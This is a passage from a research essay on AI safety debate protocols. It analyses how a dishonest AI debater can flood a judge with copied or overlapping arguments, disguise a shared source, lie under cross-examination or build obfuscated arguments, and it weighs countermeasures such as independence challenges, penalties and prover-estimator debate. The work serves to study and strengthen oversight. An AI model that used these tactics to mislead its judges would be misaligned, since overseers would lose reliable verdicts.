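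A discount also changes how people should argue. Suppose a debater has two independent pieces of evidence, a service history worth 3 to 1 and a review worth 1.5 to 1. Together they are worth 4.5 to 1. With halving, they count for 3.7 to 1 if the service history comes first and 2.6 to 1 if the review does. A debater who begins by answering a minor objection spends the most heavily weighted turn on it. The discount also rewards combining several points into the first argument, where they all count in full.

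No other formula based on strengths would let the honest debater win the thirty-point example, provided it meets two modest conditions: it treats both debaters alike, and it never gives a debater less credit because an argument is stronger. The dishonest debater restates the same point thirty times to match the honest debater's thirty arguments, which are worth 1.2 to 1 each. If each restatement were also worth 1.2 to 1, the result would be a draw. Each is worth 1.5 to 1, so the dishonest debater must do at least as well as a draw.

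### How courts deal with repetitive evidence

Courts have long had to decide how many witnesses may testify to the same thing. Kooker (2018), in *An Epistemological Argument Against Federal Rule of Evidence 403's Cumulative Evidence Clause*, quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 1827 description of the dilemma. Any limit on the number of witnesses may mislead the court by leaving one party's evidence incomplete, but without a limit, a party can overwhelm its opponent with testimony and the resulting expense and delay.

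Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value, or power to prove something. These dangers include misleading the jury, wasting time and "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence" (wording effective December 2011, as printed in Justia's *2013 US Code*). This test requires the judge to consider what the evidence would contribute, and it sets no limit on the number of items.

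Two of Kooker's cases show how this differs from counting. In one, a defendant asked to call fifteen more witnesses to show that prisoners who testified against him already knew the details of the crime. The judge refused to hear them, having decided that the defendant and one other witness had established the point. In another, a witness denied having made a statement to the police, and two officers contradicted him. A cap of two items of evidence per point would have excluded a tape recording of the statement, but the court admitted it because it had evidentiary value independent of the officers' word.

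Courts disagree about what "cumulative" means. Some ask whether a piece of evidence adds very little to the force of the rest. This is close to asking for its likelihood ratio given everything the jury has already heard, which an additive judge gets wrong. Others ask whether the jury has already heard enough. In one homicide case, the defendant and seven others had described the victim's abuse of her, and the judge refused to hear another witness, who might have been completely independent of the others. An older and narrower interpretation covers only evidence for facts that nobody has challenged.

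The clause is also meant mainly to save time, rather than to defend against flooding. The legal text *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* explains that courts exclude cumulative evidence for that reason, whereas they exclude misleading evidence because jurors may be unable to evaluate it rationally. It adds that the word "substantially" tilts the rule towards admission. Kooker thinks the clause also gives some protection against misleading the jury. He cites the plaintiffs' jury instructions in a 2005 medical case, which said that many witnesses who all say the same thing are worth no more than one credible opinion. That is good advice about copies, but jurors who followed it literally would also ignore agreement among independent experts.

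Kooker wants to narrow the clause drastically or abolish it. A judge who rules that further evidence is needless has to know what the jurors already believe and how the new evidence would affect them, and Kooker argues that the judge can only guess. One juror might find five police officers less persuasive than a single priest, while another might react the opposite way. He accepts that the risk of error is small in extreme cases and that courts rarely exclude evidence under the clause.

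An AI judge that states a probability after every argument removes part of this difficulty. The designers can also run the same debate with and without an argument, which no court can do with a jury. But these methods measure only how far the argument moves the judge. With an additive judge, every copied review moves the log-odds by the same 0.41, so the measurement doesn't show that the review is redundant. Whoever makes the ruling still has to compare the arguments' content and sources.

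A ruling that either admits or excludes each argument also handles partial overlap poorly. In the example of the twelve reviewers who partly relied on the same road test, each review adds something. A lenient court might therefore admit all twelve, which the additive judge would count in full, while a strict court might admit only one. Admitting five would be almost exactly right, but the court would need a good estimate of the overlap to know that.

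| Rule | What it stops | What it costs | How a debater adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the best argument | All gains from repetition | All other evidence | Puts everything into one argument |
| Argument cap | Long floods, if the other side has a stronger argument | Independent evidence beyond the cap | Bundles several points into one argument |
| Word limit | Winning by sheer length | Explanations of subtle points | Uses short, emphatic claims and bluffs |
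| Weight limit per argument | A single overrated argument deciding the debate | Strong evidence counts too little, so fewer copies win | Splits one argument into several |
| Weight limit per side | A flood outweighing an opponent who also reaches the limit | Clear wins become draws | Floods to force a draw |
| Weight limit per source | Copies with a known common source | Independent facts from the same source | Picks evidence whose common source is hard to see |
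| Minimum strength | Floods of trivial points | Weak but independent evidence | Bundles points until they pass |
| Halving successive arguments | Most of the gain from copies | Nearly everything after the first few arguments | Leads with the strongest point and bundles |
| Ruling on content, as under Rule 403 | Repetition that the person ruling recognises | Time, and useful evidence excluded by mistake | Makes related arguments look unrelated |

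## Can the opponent restore the guarantees by contesting independence?

The correct way to add up overlapping arguments is to rate each one in the light of those the judge has already heard. A favourable review then counts by how much more often reliable cars get one than unreliable cars with the same inspection and the same earlier reviews. In general, the k-th argument gets the likelihood ratio

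P(Eₖ | H and E₁, …, Eₖ₋₁) / P(Eₖ | not H and E₁, …, Eₖ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, the product of these ratios equals the likelihood ratio of all the arguments together, however the arguments depend on one another. The additive rule is the special case in which earlier arguments don't change the ratios of later ones.

The next table illustrates the rule with the favourable reviews from the car example. A copy earns nothing.

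| Review | Independent owners | Partly overlapping | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 3rd | 1.5 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 12th | 1.5 | 1.14 | 1 |
| All twelve together | 130 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

The order of the arguments affects how much credit each one gets, but not the total. For example, a reviewer might only pass on the verdict of a magazine's road test, and misreport it 10% of the time. If the judge hears the review first, it counts 1.38 to 1, and the road test then multiplies those odds by 1.09, for a total of 1.5 to 1. If the judge hears the road test first, it counts for the full 1.5 to 1 and the review adds nothing.

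Approximations can lose this property. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) compares programs that work out which of several conflicting websites to believe. One of them, DEPEN, counts the sources' votes in order of how likely the sources are to depend on one another. When two sources tied, their order could change between runs, and the program's accuracy varied slightly over 20 runs on data about books.

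### What the exact rule would restore

A judge who could rate arguments this way would match the judge in Kovařík and Carey's general model, so their guarantee for sufficiently long debates would hold again.

Contesting independence would not restore the other advantages of independent evidence. The order of speaking could matter again, because the last argument can change how much the earlier ones count. Early stopping would also be unsafe, because a debater's next argument can be stronger than any so far. In the odometer example, the old invoice becomes powerful only once the other side has cited the low mileage.

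Restoring the guarantees this way is difficult because the judge would have to know so many probabilities. For twelve reviews that are each favourable or unfavourable, an additive judge needs 24, since it must know how likely each review is to be favourable for a reliable car and for an unreliable one. To know the probability of every combination of reviews for both kinds of car, the judge would need 8,190. Past cases would be little help in estimating these, since few unreliable cars have a bad inspection and eleven favourable reviews.

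The debaters could supply some of these numbers. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a related problem with claims that depend on each other. A dishonest debater argues that the honest answer is wrong if A and B are both true. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but not which. Giving each a 50% chance would suggest a 25% chance that both are true, though the honest debater knows they can't both be. The proposed remedy is to have debaters answer each question assuming that the earlier answers in the same argument are correct. The honest debater can then give A a 50% chance, and B a 0% chance if A is true. This is the chain rule of probability applied to subclaims, and it requires somebody who knows how the subclaims are related.

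### How a challenge would work

An independence challenge tries to approximate the exact rule when the judge doesn't know how the arguments are related. The judge starts by adding, and corrects the sum only where a debater objects. One version would go like this:

1. The challenger names a cluster, such as all twelve reviews.
2. The challenger alleges a common source, such as a press release, and says whether the reviews add anything to it.
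3. The debater who presented the reviews concedes the point or replies to it.
4. The judge merges arguments that add nothing to the source, re-rates those that add something, and leaves the others alone.
5. A program recalculates the total.

If the judge accepts that all twelve reviews reword the press release, they count as one argument, at 1.5 to 1, and the probability that the car is reliable falls from 86.6% back to 7.0%. If the reply shows that three of the reviewers are owners who had never seen the press release, the other nine merge into one argument, which leaves four arguments and a probability of 20.2%. If the reviewers each rely on the same road test half the time, re-rating gives 27.1%. Contesting independence thus has the same effect as limiting the weight of each source, with the opponent identifying the sources.

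In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debate rules they developed at OpenAI in late 2019, which include a similar step. A debater may object to any part of the other's argument. The other debater either concedes the objection, which then becomes part of their own argument, or challenges it, and the next round can be about whether the objection is right.

However, a researcher commenting on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, notes that concessions make little sense in a current protocol unless debaters get some reward for them. In an independence challenge, the designer could penalize a debater less for conceding a copy than for defending it and losing.

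### How many challenges it takes

A challenger can name a whole cluster of copied arguments in a single challenge. Eleven links are enough to connect twelve copies, whereas a challenger who had to contest all 66 pairs one by one would soon run out of time.

The opponent needs more successful challenges to break up several small clusters than one large one. If the twelve reviews come from four independent press releases, three reviews each, the correct probability is 20.2%. One successful challenge lowers the judge's belief from 86.6% to 74.2%, and a second lowers it to 56.2%, so the false verdict still stands. A third lowers it to 36.3%, which reverses the verdict.

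The next table shows other ways of dividing the twelve reviews. The last column assumes that the opponent challenges every cluster and has an 80% chance of winning each challenge, independently of the others.

| Clusters | Reviews in each | Correct probability | Successes needed to reverse the verdict | Chance of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7.0% | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 6 | 10.1% | 1 | 96% |
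| 3 | 4 | 14.4% | 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 3 | 20.2% | 3 | 82% |
| 6 | 2 | 36.3% | 5 | 66% |

A debater can't split a flood into smaller clusters indefinitely, because each new cluster needs a new source, and a new source is real evidence. So the correct probability rises as the clusters get smaller.

A challenge also takes a turn that the opponent could use to present evidence. Breaking up a cluster of three removes 0.81 from the log-odds if it succeeds, or 0.65 on average at an 80% success rate. A new argument worth 2 to 1 would remove slightly more than that average. Settling challenges outside the main debate would help. Barnes and colleagues put their cross-examination there so that it wouldn't use up the judge's attention.

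### Showing that arguments share a source

Database researchers have studied how to recognise copying between websites. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source gets every employer right, but two others copy a source that is wrong about three of the researchers, so a majority vote gets those three wrong.

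The main clue to copying is shared mistakes, which teachers also use to catch pupils copying in a multiple-choice test. Independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same error. If reviewers misstate the size of a car's boot 5% of the time, and there are ten equally common wrong figures, two independent reviewers will give the same wrong figure once in 4,000 cases. If one copied the other, they will do so once in 20. A shared wrong figure therefore favours copying by 200 to 1, while a shared correct figure favours it by only 1.05 to 1.

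*Data Fusion* (2015) describes models that use such clues to calculate the probability of copying between each pair of sources. But the models have to know which statements are false, which requires knowing which sources to trust. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) explains how programs handle this circularity. They guess the truth, use the guess to estimate who copied whom, revise the guess, and repeat. A debate judge has a simpler option when the shared mistake is about something easy to check. For example, the judge can look up the size of the boot without knowing whether the car is reliable.

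Berti-Equille and colleagues list several reasons why similarity alone is a poor guide to whether sources have copied. Accurate sources agree without copying, as do people with the same tastes. Copying can be hard to spot, because a copier may take only part of its material from elsewhere, change the wording, or fall behind when the original changes. The original may also be missing from the data. An AI debater could deliberately disguise copied evidence by correcting the misprints in a press release and never mentioning where the text came from.

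### Dependence that pairwise checks miss

Comparing arguments two at a time can miss dependence even when every comparison is perfect. If you toss two fair coins and let a third variable record whether they match, any two of the three are independent, but together those two determine the third.

A biased version of this construction works on arguments that carry evidence. The table gives invented frequencies for three reviews of each car.

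| Favourable reviews out of three | Reliable cars | Unreliable cars |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 16% |
| 2 | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 72% |
| 0 | 16% | 12% |

If each reviewer is equally likely to be the odd one out, each review is favourable for 60% of reliable cars and 40% of unreliable ones, so a favourable review is the usual 1.5 to 1 evidence that a car is reliable. Any two reviews are both favourable for 36% of reliable cars and 16% of unreliable ones, as they would be if they were independent. But three favourable reviews are more common for unreliable cars. An additive judge counts them as 3.4 to 1 evidence that the car is reliable, when they are 1.33 to 1 evidence that it is unreliable.

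A judge would have to check 4,083 groups to rule out every such arrangement among twelve arguments. These arrangements seem unlikely to arise by accident, since ordinary copying also makes pairs of arguments agree too often. They matter mainly if a debater can design the evidence.

Statistical tests have a more general limit. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that if a test keeps its false alarm rate below a fixed threshold for every continuous distribution, it can't detect any dependence more often than that threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the test finds a real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) explains that for every dependent case, there is an independent one that the test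 can't distinguish from it.

This doesn't rule out testing in the simplest debates, where the claim is either true or false. If the judge has records of many past cases, it can look for correlations separately among the true cases and the false ones. The theorem applies when the answer is a continuous quantity, such as how many kilometres an engine will last. Hardly any two engines last exactly the same distance, so the judge has no groups of cases with the same answer to examine.

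Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, considered a weaker requirement: the false-alarm rate only has to settle at the allowed limit as the data grow, at a speed that may vary from case to case. Even then, for any test there are some dependent cases that it flags barely more often than its false-alarm rate. But she also constructed a test that eventually detects all dependence above a chosen strength.

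*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) explains that researchers can do better only by adding assumptions about how the data arise. A challenger who points to a press release similarly offers an explanation for why the reviews agree. The judge can assess that explanation in a single debate, where there is usually too little data for a test.

### Who should have to prove it?

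The opponent may suspect a common source without being able to show it. Barnes and Christiano met this problem in debates about physics. An expert might distrust an argument only because of a feeling gained from solving many similar problems, and debate gives the expert no good way to convey it to the judge. Barnes and Christiano were discussing arguments with a hidden flaw that neither debater can locate, but a debater who has read thousands of reviews could have the same difficulty.

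A suspicion of copying can still matter a lot if the judge reasons about it correctly. If a car is reliable, twelve independent reviews will all be favourable only 0.2% of the time, but twelve copies of one review will all be favourable 60% of the time, so unanimous praise suggests copying. The next table shows how much weight a judge should give the reviews if the judge initially sees some chance that all twelve are copies and otherwise assumes they are independent.

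| Initial probability of copying | Value of the twelve reviews | Probability that the car is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 to 1 | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 6.7 to 1 | 25.0% |
| 1% | 2.0 to 1 | 9.2% |
| 10% | 1.5 to 1 | 7.2% |

This calculation assumes that the judge has seen every review, or a random selection. If the debater picked twelve favourable reviews from a larger number, they would agree even if they were independent, so the judge could infer little about copying from their agreement.

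By the same reasoning, even a debater whose reviews really do come from twelve separate owners has to get the initial probability of copying below about 1 in 4,000 before the reviews can outweigh the inspection.

Requiring the challenger to prove dependence will let through copies with an untraceable source, while requiring the presenter to prove independence will block genuine evidence whose origins are obscure. In the car example, both mistakes produce the same error of 4.46 in log-odds, so the better default would depend on whether copies or genuine reviews are more common among the unclear cases. However, training would change that proportion. If the challenger had the burden of proof, debaters would learn to look for untraceable sources, and copies would become more common among the unclear cases. They would learn to challenge everything if the burden were on the presenter.

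American policy debate, a competitive student format, gives the burden of proof to the side that proposes a change. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* explains that this side gets the last speech in return. For disputes about independence, it makes more sense to assign the burden according to who knows what. The challenger would first have to name a possible shared source and give a reason to suspect it, which would prevent blanket objections. The presenter, who ought to know where the arguments came from, would then have to explain the origin of each one. An honest debater who found a review online and knows nothing about its author would find this hard, but such a review is also weak grounds for claiming a separate opinion.

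### When a penalty deters flooding

If the only consequence of a successful challenge is that the copies merge, a debater loses little by trying. Let G be the reward that a debater gains from a flood that goes unpunished, d the probability that the opponent challenges it successfully, and L an additional penalty if that happens. On average, flooding then changes the debater's reward by

(1 − d) × G − d × L

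This is negative, and flooding doesn't pay, if

L > G × (1 − d) / d

If the detection probability d is 50%, the penalty must exceed the gain. At 20%, it must be more than four times the gain, and at 10%, more than nine times. Detection has several stages, so d can easily be lower than it seems. If the opponent notices 80% of floods, challenges 80% of those, and wins 80% of the challenges, d is only 51%.

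Even a moderate penalty reduces the share of restatements the judge must recognise. In the earlier choice between restating the service history and presenting a new review, the judge had to recognise at least 63% of restatements to make the review the better move. If the debater loses as much for each recognised restatement as it would have gained had the restatement gone unrecognised, measured in log-odds, 32% is enough. The penalty should reduce the debater's reward without changing the judge's belief, since a debater's bad conduct is not evidence about the car.

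Penalties also fall on honest debaters when the judge merges their arguments by mistake. If this happens with probability f, and genuine evidence gains as much as a flood, an honest debater will still present it as long as L is below G × (1 − f) / f. With d at 50% and f at 10%, any penalty between one and nine times G deters the flood without leading the honest debater to withhold evidence. If the judge merges genuine arguments as often as copies, no penalty can do both. The range can also disappear when a genuine argument gains much less than a flood. If it gains a tenth as much, with d and f unchanged, the honest debater would withhold it under any penalty above 0.9 × G, but deterring the flood takes a penalty above G.

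Failed challenges also need a penalty, because a dishonest debater can contest honest evidence. If one such challenge succeeds against the twelve separate owners, the judge's belief falls from a correct 86.6% to 7.0%. If the penalty equals the gain from a successful challenge, debaters benefit on average only when their challenges succeed more than half the time.

Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic, whatever the result, because debaters could otherwise keep a debate from ending by asking the same question over and over. A similar penalty would limit frivolous independence challenges too, but if it were large, challenging a pair of copied reviews would not be worthwhile, and a flood of such pairs would get through.

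A debater who is likely to lose is hard to deter. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has more than a 10% chance of success. A commenter on their post found the same weakness in a rule that let a team win by guessing which of two answers came from a particular opponent. Even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a team with less than a 50% chance of winning would do better to guess blindly. A fixed deduction from the score avoids this because it penalizes even a debater who has already lost.

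### Debates about fair arguing

Kovařík and Carey suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, as one defence against stalling, manipulation and selective evidence. They warn that this second debate may sometimes be harder to judge than the original question. An independence challenge is a small debate of this kind, and whether the warning applies depends on the evidence. Comparing twelve reviews with a press release takes a few minutes. But showing that two mechanics' errors have a correlation of 0.1 would require comparing their scores on about 780 cars, and inspecting the car again would be much quicker.

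Barnes and Christiano also have a rule for arguments in which every claim is true but the whole is misleading. Each round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given everything the debaters said in that round, and the honest debater can make this question the topic of the next round. The opponent can therefore object to the twelve reviews even though all of them are real, but the judge still has to decide how much they overlap.

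A Bayesian network could make the dispute more precise. It is a diagram in which each fact is a node and arrows show which facts directly influence which others. Kovařík and Carey propose such networks as a way to model how debaters' claims and commitments fit together, not as a repair for overlapping evidence. For the twelve reviewers who partly rely on a magazine, the additive judge's diagram has an arrow from the car to each review. The correct diagram also has an arrow from the car to the road test, and one from the road test to each review. An opponent who contests independence is then claiming that the judge's diagram is missing certain arrows.

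The corrected diagram requires two probabilities for the road test and four for each review, or 50 in total. This is about twice the additive judge's 24, but far fewer than 8,190. Kovařík and Carey doubt that such networks are useful in practice, because they are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation. Twelve reviews and one magazine take very little computation. Obtaining the arrows is harder, since the debaters will disagree about them. One proposal is to debate the structure of the evidence within a later protocol, prover-estimator debate.

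Evidence about independence can itself be dependent. Say the challenger has found the same wrong boot size in two reviews, which favours copying by 200 to 1. The other debater answers with statements from people who saw the reviewers at work, each favouring independence by 1.5 to 1. A judge who starts from even odds and adds up the evidence will favour independence after fourteen statements, even if one publicist wrote them all. The challenger can contest the independence of the statements, but the evidence about that can be dependent too.

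Rules can end this regress, but they don't guarantee a correct verdict. Barnes and colleagues limit the number of rounds and let the winner of the last round win the whole debate, so the verdict is only as reliable as the judge's answer to the last question. More rounds help if the questions get easier. In disputes about sources they often do, because the dispute can end with a question the judge can check, such as whether two texts contain the same wrong number.

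When deciding whether to merge, the judge can also go by the strongest piece of evidence instead of adding. This is a choice between two options, and de Oliveira and colleagues found this strategy to be among the safest for such choices. The judge would then base the decision on the shared mistake, and no number of statements worth 1.5 to 1 could change that. However, the judge would miss copying that shows only in many small signs.

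### Would cross-examination expose a shared source?

Barnes and colleagues tested debates on short but confusing physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The goal was for the judge to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates failed. The dishonest debater dodged questions, and both sides often repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling point.

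When Barnes and colleagues made the debates more structured, dishonest debaters used ambiguous wording and changed what they meant to suit the current question. Cross-examination counters this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was right after making a statement. The copy knows nothing of what came later, so it can't adapt its answer. The opponent may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The debater therefore has to commit to one meaning or risk being caught in a contradiction.

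A shared source is harder to expose than an ambiguous term, which has to mean two things at once. The opponent could ask the copy who wrote a review and what the author had read, and an honest answer would reveal the press release. But a dishonest debater could falsely say that the author was an owner without contradicting anything else in the argument.

Questioning the copies separately about details might expose the lie, because they can't agree on a story. They may give different dates for when the owner bought the car, for example. If each further copy has a 50% chance of inventing the same date as the first, ten copies all agree only 0.2% of the time. But a debater could settle the details before presenting the review, or say that it doesn't know the author. Barnes and colleagues hope that evasive answers will count against a debater who later relies on the point. Here, that would mean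 refusing to count the review as a separate opinion.

Requiring debaters to state where each argument comes from when they present it would therefore help. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, and a debater whom the judge catches in a lie should lose. A debater can present twelve real reviews that aren't independent without lying, but would be lying if they also said that the twelve reviewers reached their opinions separately.

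The evidence for cross-examination is encouraging but informal. Barnes and colleagues report that it seemed to help in several practical examples, but give no success rates. They couldn't copy their human debaters, so they let the debaters go back and replay part of the debate, and relied on their good faith. They also avoided questions that depend on observational evidence rather than understanding. They dropped one about the behaviour of slinkies because there were videos of the behaviour but nobody could explain it. Debates that add up evidence are largely about questions that depend on observational evidence.

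Students of policy debate also cross-examine each other for three minutes after each opening speech. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes this as the moment to expose deception and bad citations. Yet many of these debaters read at about 300 words a minute, or 2,400 words in an eight-minute speech, to fit in as many arguments as possible.

Cross-examination can reveal only what the debater knows. Barnes and colleagues assume that two copies of one model know the same things, which helps the opponent recognise a shared source that the other debater is hiding. But if neither debater has realised that the seats, the receipts and the polished wheels all reflect a tidy seller, every copy will truthfully answer that it knows of no connection between the three.

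## Can a debate protocol do without the independence assumption?

An opponent cannot contest an overlap that neither debater has noticed. A protocol could avoid having to find overlaps by accepting only arguments whose conclusions would still hold despite errors in their parts, even correlated errors. Prover-estimator debate is a good test of this idea because its first version, from June 2025, used independent evidence to get such arguments, while the July 2026 revision does not.

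### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, a dishonest debater splits a claim into parts so that both debaters know one of the parts is wrong but neither can find it. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows this is false but doesn't know which range to attack. If they pick one, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ranges, and the honest debater again doesn't know which to attack.

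In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the defence is to be true. So the honest debater doesn't have to find the error.

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. A fixed rule determines how they support the claim, for example that it is true if most of them are.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
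3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim, until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim has to match the result of applying the rule to the new probabilities for its subclaims. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the rule.

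If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Nine times out of ten, the prover picks a true subclaim and can gain 0.1 by saying that the estimate was too low. The tenth time, it picks the false one and loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't gain by disputing, on average over many questions. If each round has few subclaims, this estimator doesn't need much more computation than the prover.

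But a dishonest estimator can exploit the same freedom. Suppose an honest prover's argument has ten subclaims, all true and all needed for the conclusion. The estimator gives each a 93% chance and treats them as independent, so the conclusion gets a 48% chance. This roughly halves the probability of a true claim, but the estimate for any subclaim the prover could pick is only seven points off.

### Stability from independent evidence

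Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. In the 2025 version, an argument has stability ρ if changing the correct probabilities of its subclaims by less than ε changes the probability of its conclusion by less than ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. The main theorem requires a ρ of 1/2, so errors have to shrink by half at every step. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), gives the example of an estimator that assigns each subclaim a probability of 90% and should therefore assign the main claim about 95%.

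This is a strict requirement. Barnes pointed out in the comments that it excludes every argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps to be correct. She also doubted that the protocol solves the examples in which she originally described obfuscated arguments.

The protocol is of little use for questions without a stable argument, because an honest prover may lose on them. It remains safe, because a dishonest prover can't profit on average, whether or not its argument is stable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, bases a wider argument for an AI system's safety on such a protocol. One of its assumptions is that small variations in the input probabilities don't much affect the result.

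Majority votes can make an argument stable. If three independent witnesses are each wrong 10% of the time, at least two of them are wrong only 2.8% of the time. The 2025 paper turns this into a general method for questions with enough independent evidence, a condition that it calls s-supportedness. Checking an argument in full would mean asking people to judge many small questions. A problem is s-supported if, for each of these questions, there are s other questions that point to the same answer, and each of them satisfies

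P(it gives the correct answer | the answers to the other supporting questions) ≥ 1 − ε/4n

Here n is the length of the original problem in bits. With an ε of 0.1 and a problem of 1,000 bits, each supporting answer may be wrong at most 0.0025% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the method would also work with answers that are right only two-thirds of the time, if there were more of them. More importantly, each supporting answer must stay reliable whatever the other answers are, even when some of them are wrong, so the errors can't have a significant common cause.

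Theorem 8.3 shows that every s-supported problem with a large enough s has a stable argument. The construction goes back to John von Neumann's 1956 work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. At each level of the argument, the construction makes several copies of the level below, supplies each copy with fresh evidence, and takes a majority vote on every result. The evidence needed multiplies with each level, so an argument with four levels and five copies at each would need 5⁴, or 625, independent pieces of evidence for every question in the original argument.

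Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that nobody can verify s-supportedness by calling the oracle, their term for asking a person to judge a question. A person can say whether a piece of evidence holds up, but a list of such verdicts on one problem doesn't show whether they would all have been wrong together. Knowing that requires knowing how the evidence came about.

The safety of the voting method also depends on this knowledge. Its debaters argue about whether most of the supporting evidence points to "yes", rather than about the original question. The two questions almost always have the same answer if the pieces of evidence are independent. Otherwise, the debaters may correctly conclude that most of the evidence points to "yes" when the true answer is "no", and the protocol then rewards the prover for a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could argue about the structure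 of the evidence, but they leave open how to do this in general.

For some subjects, it is hard even to say what independent evidence would be. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau proposed an experiment in which debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof uses a particular theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present another correct proof that doesn't use the theorem, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and it isn't obvious which of those considerations would be independent of each other.

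### Stability under any correlation

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem and leaves out the voting construction. It also changes what the estimator must provide. In the 2025 version, the estimator gave the probability of each subclaim in turn, given randomly drawn answers to the earlier subclaims. In the revised version, it gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 such combinations.

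The definition of stability changes accordingly. The 2025 definition covered only errors that shift each subclaim's probability by less than ε, whatever the earlier answers were. This excludes errors with a shared cause, because if all the subclaims fail together, one failure makes the next certain. The revised definition allows each subclaim's overall probability to be off by up to ε, and the errors may be correlated in any way.

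Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug, where the stability is 4. A majority vote has this stability if, for example, two-thirds of a large number of studies are favourable. To change the result, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which would leave only half of all the studies favourable. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, then on average 1% of them are wrong. The chance that at least a quarter of them are wrong is therefore at most 4%, however correlated the errors are.

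Li and colleagues showed in an October 2026 paper that this kind of stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions a randomised checker has to ask. A block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all wrong, would change the conclusion. Each block gets a weight of zero or more, and for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may total at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight the blocks can have under this restriction.

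This measures stability because we can multiply each weight by a small ε and treat the result as the probability that exactly that block is wrong. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability at most ε, but the conclusion is wrong with probability ε times the total weight. For a majority vote, the best choice is to give equal weight to all the smallest blocks that change the result. The sensitivity is then the number of votes for the winning side divided by the number of those votes that would have to be wrong to change the result.

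| Rule | Studies in favour | Errors that would change the result | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | 99 | 50 | 1.98 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 must be favourable | 99 | 1 | 99 |

The stability can never fall below 1 if any set of errors would change the conclusion, because all the errors in that set may occur together. The 1/2 that the 2025 theorem required is therefore impossible under the new definition, and errors can now grow from level to level. With a stability of 4, an error of one percentage point in the lowest subclaims can become 4 points one level up, 16 after two levels, and 64 after three.

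This growth determines how much work it takes to find a lie. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the prover answers every subclaim. The opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random for the next round, with probabilities set by the weights that solve a companion problem to the one above. If the prover's claim is false, this choice leads to a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ in each round. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, one debate catches a dishonest prover with a probability of at least 1/64, and about 300 debates would catch it with 99% probability. If each claim split into 99 subclaims, checking all those at the third level would take 970,299 judgements.

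Li and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for every question, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds on average. They also prove that no protocol that uses only people's verdicts, and nothing else about how people judge, can do fundamentally better than ρ multiplied by itself once per level. The designer of their protocol chooses the highest permitted ρ, so a three-step proof, which has a stability of 3, could qualify, although a hundred-step proof would take a great deal of work to check.

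Prover-estimator debate may also need too much computation. In the revised version, the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, up from 2²ᵠ in 2025. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion instead of about a million. For a vote on 101 pieces of evidence, it would be about 10⁹¹. This is an upper bound, and a practical estimator might need much less, but the proof doesn't provide a feasible way to estimate every pattern of correlation among so many votes.

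### What correlation costs a majority vote

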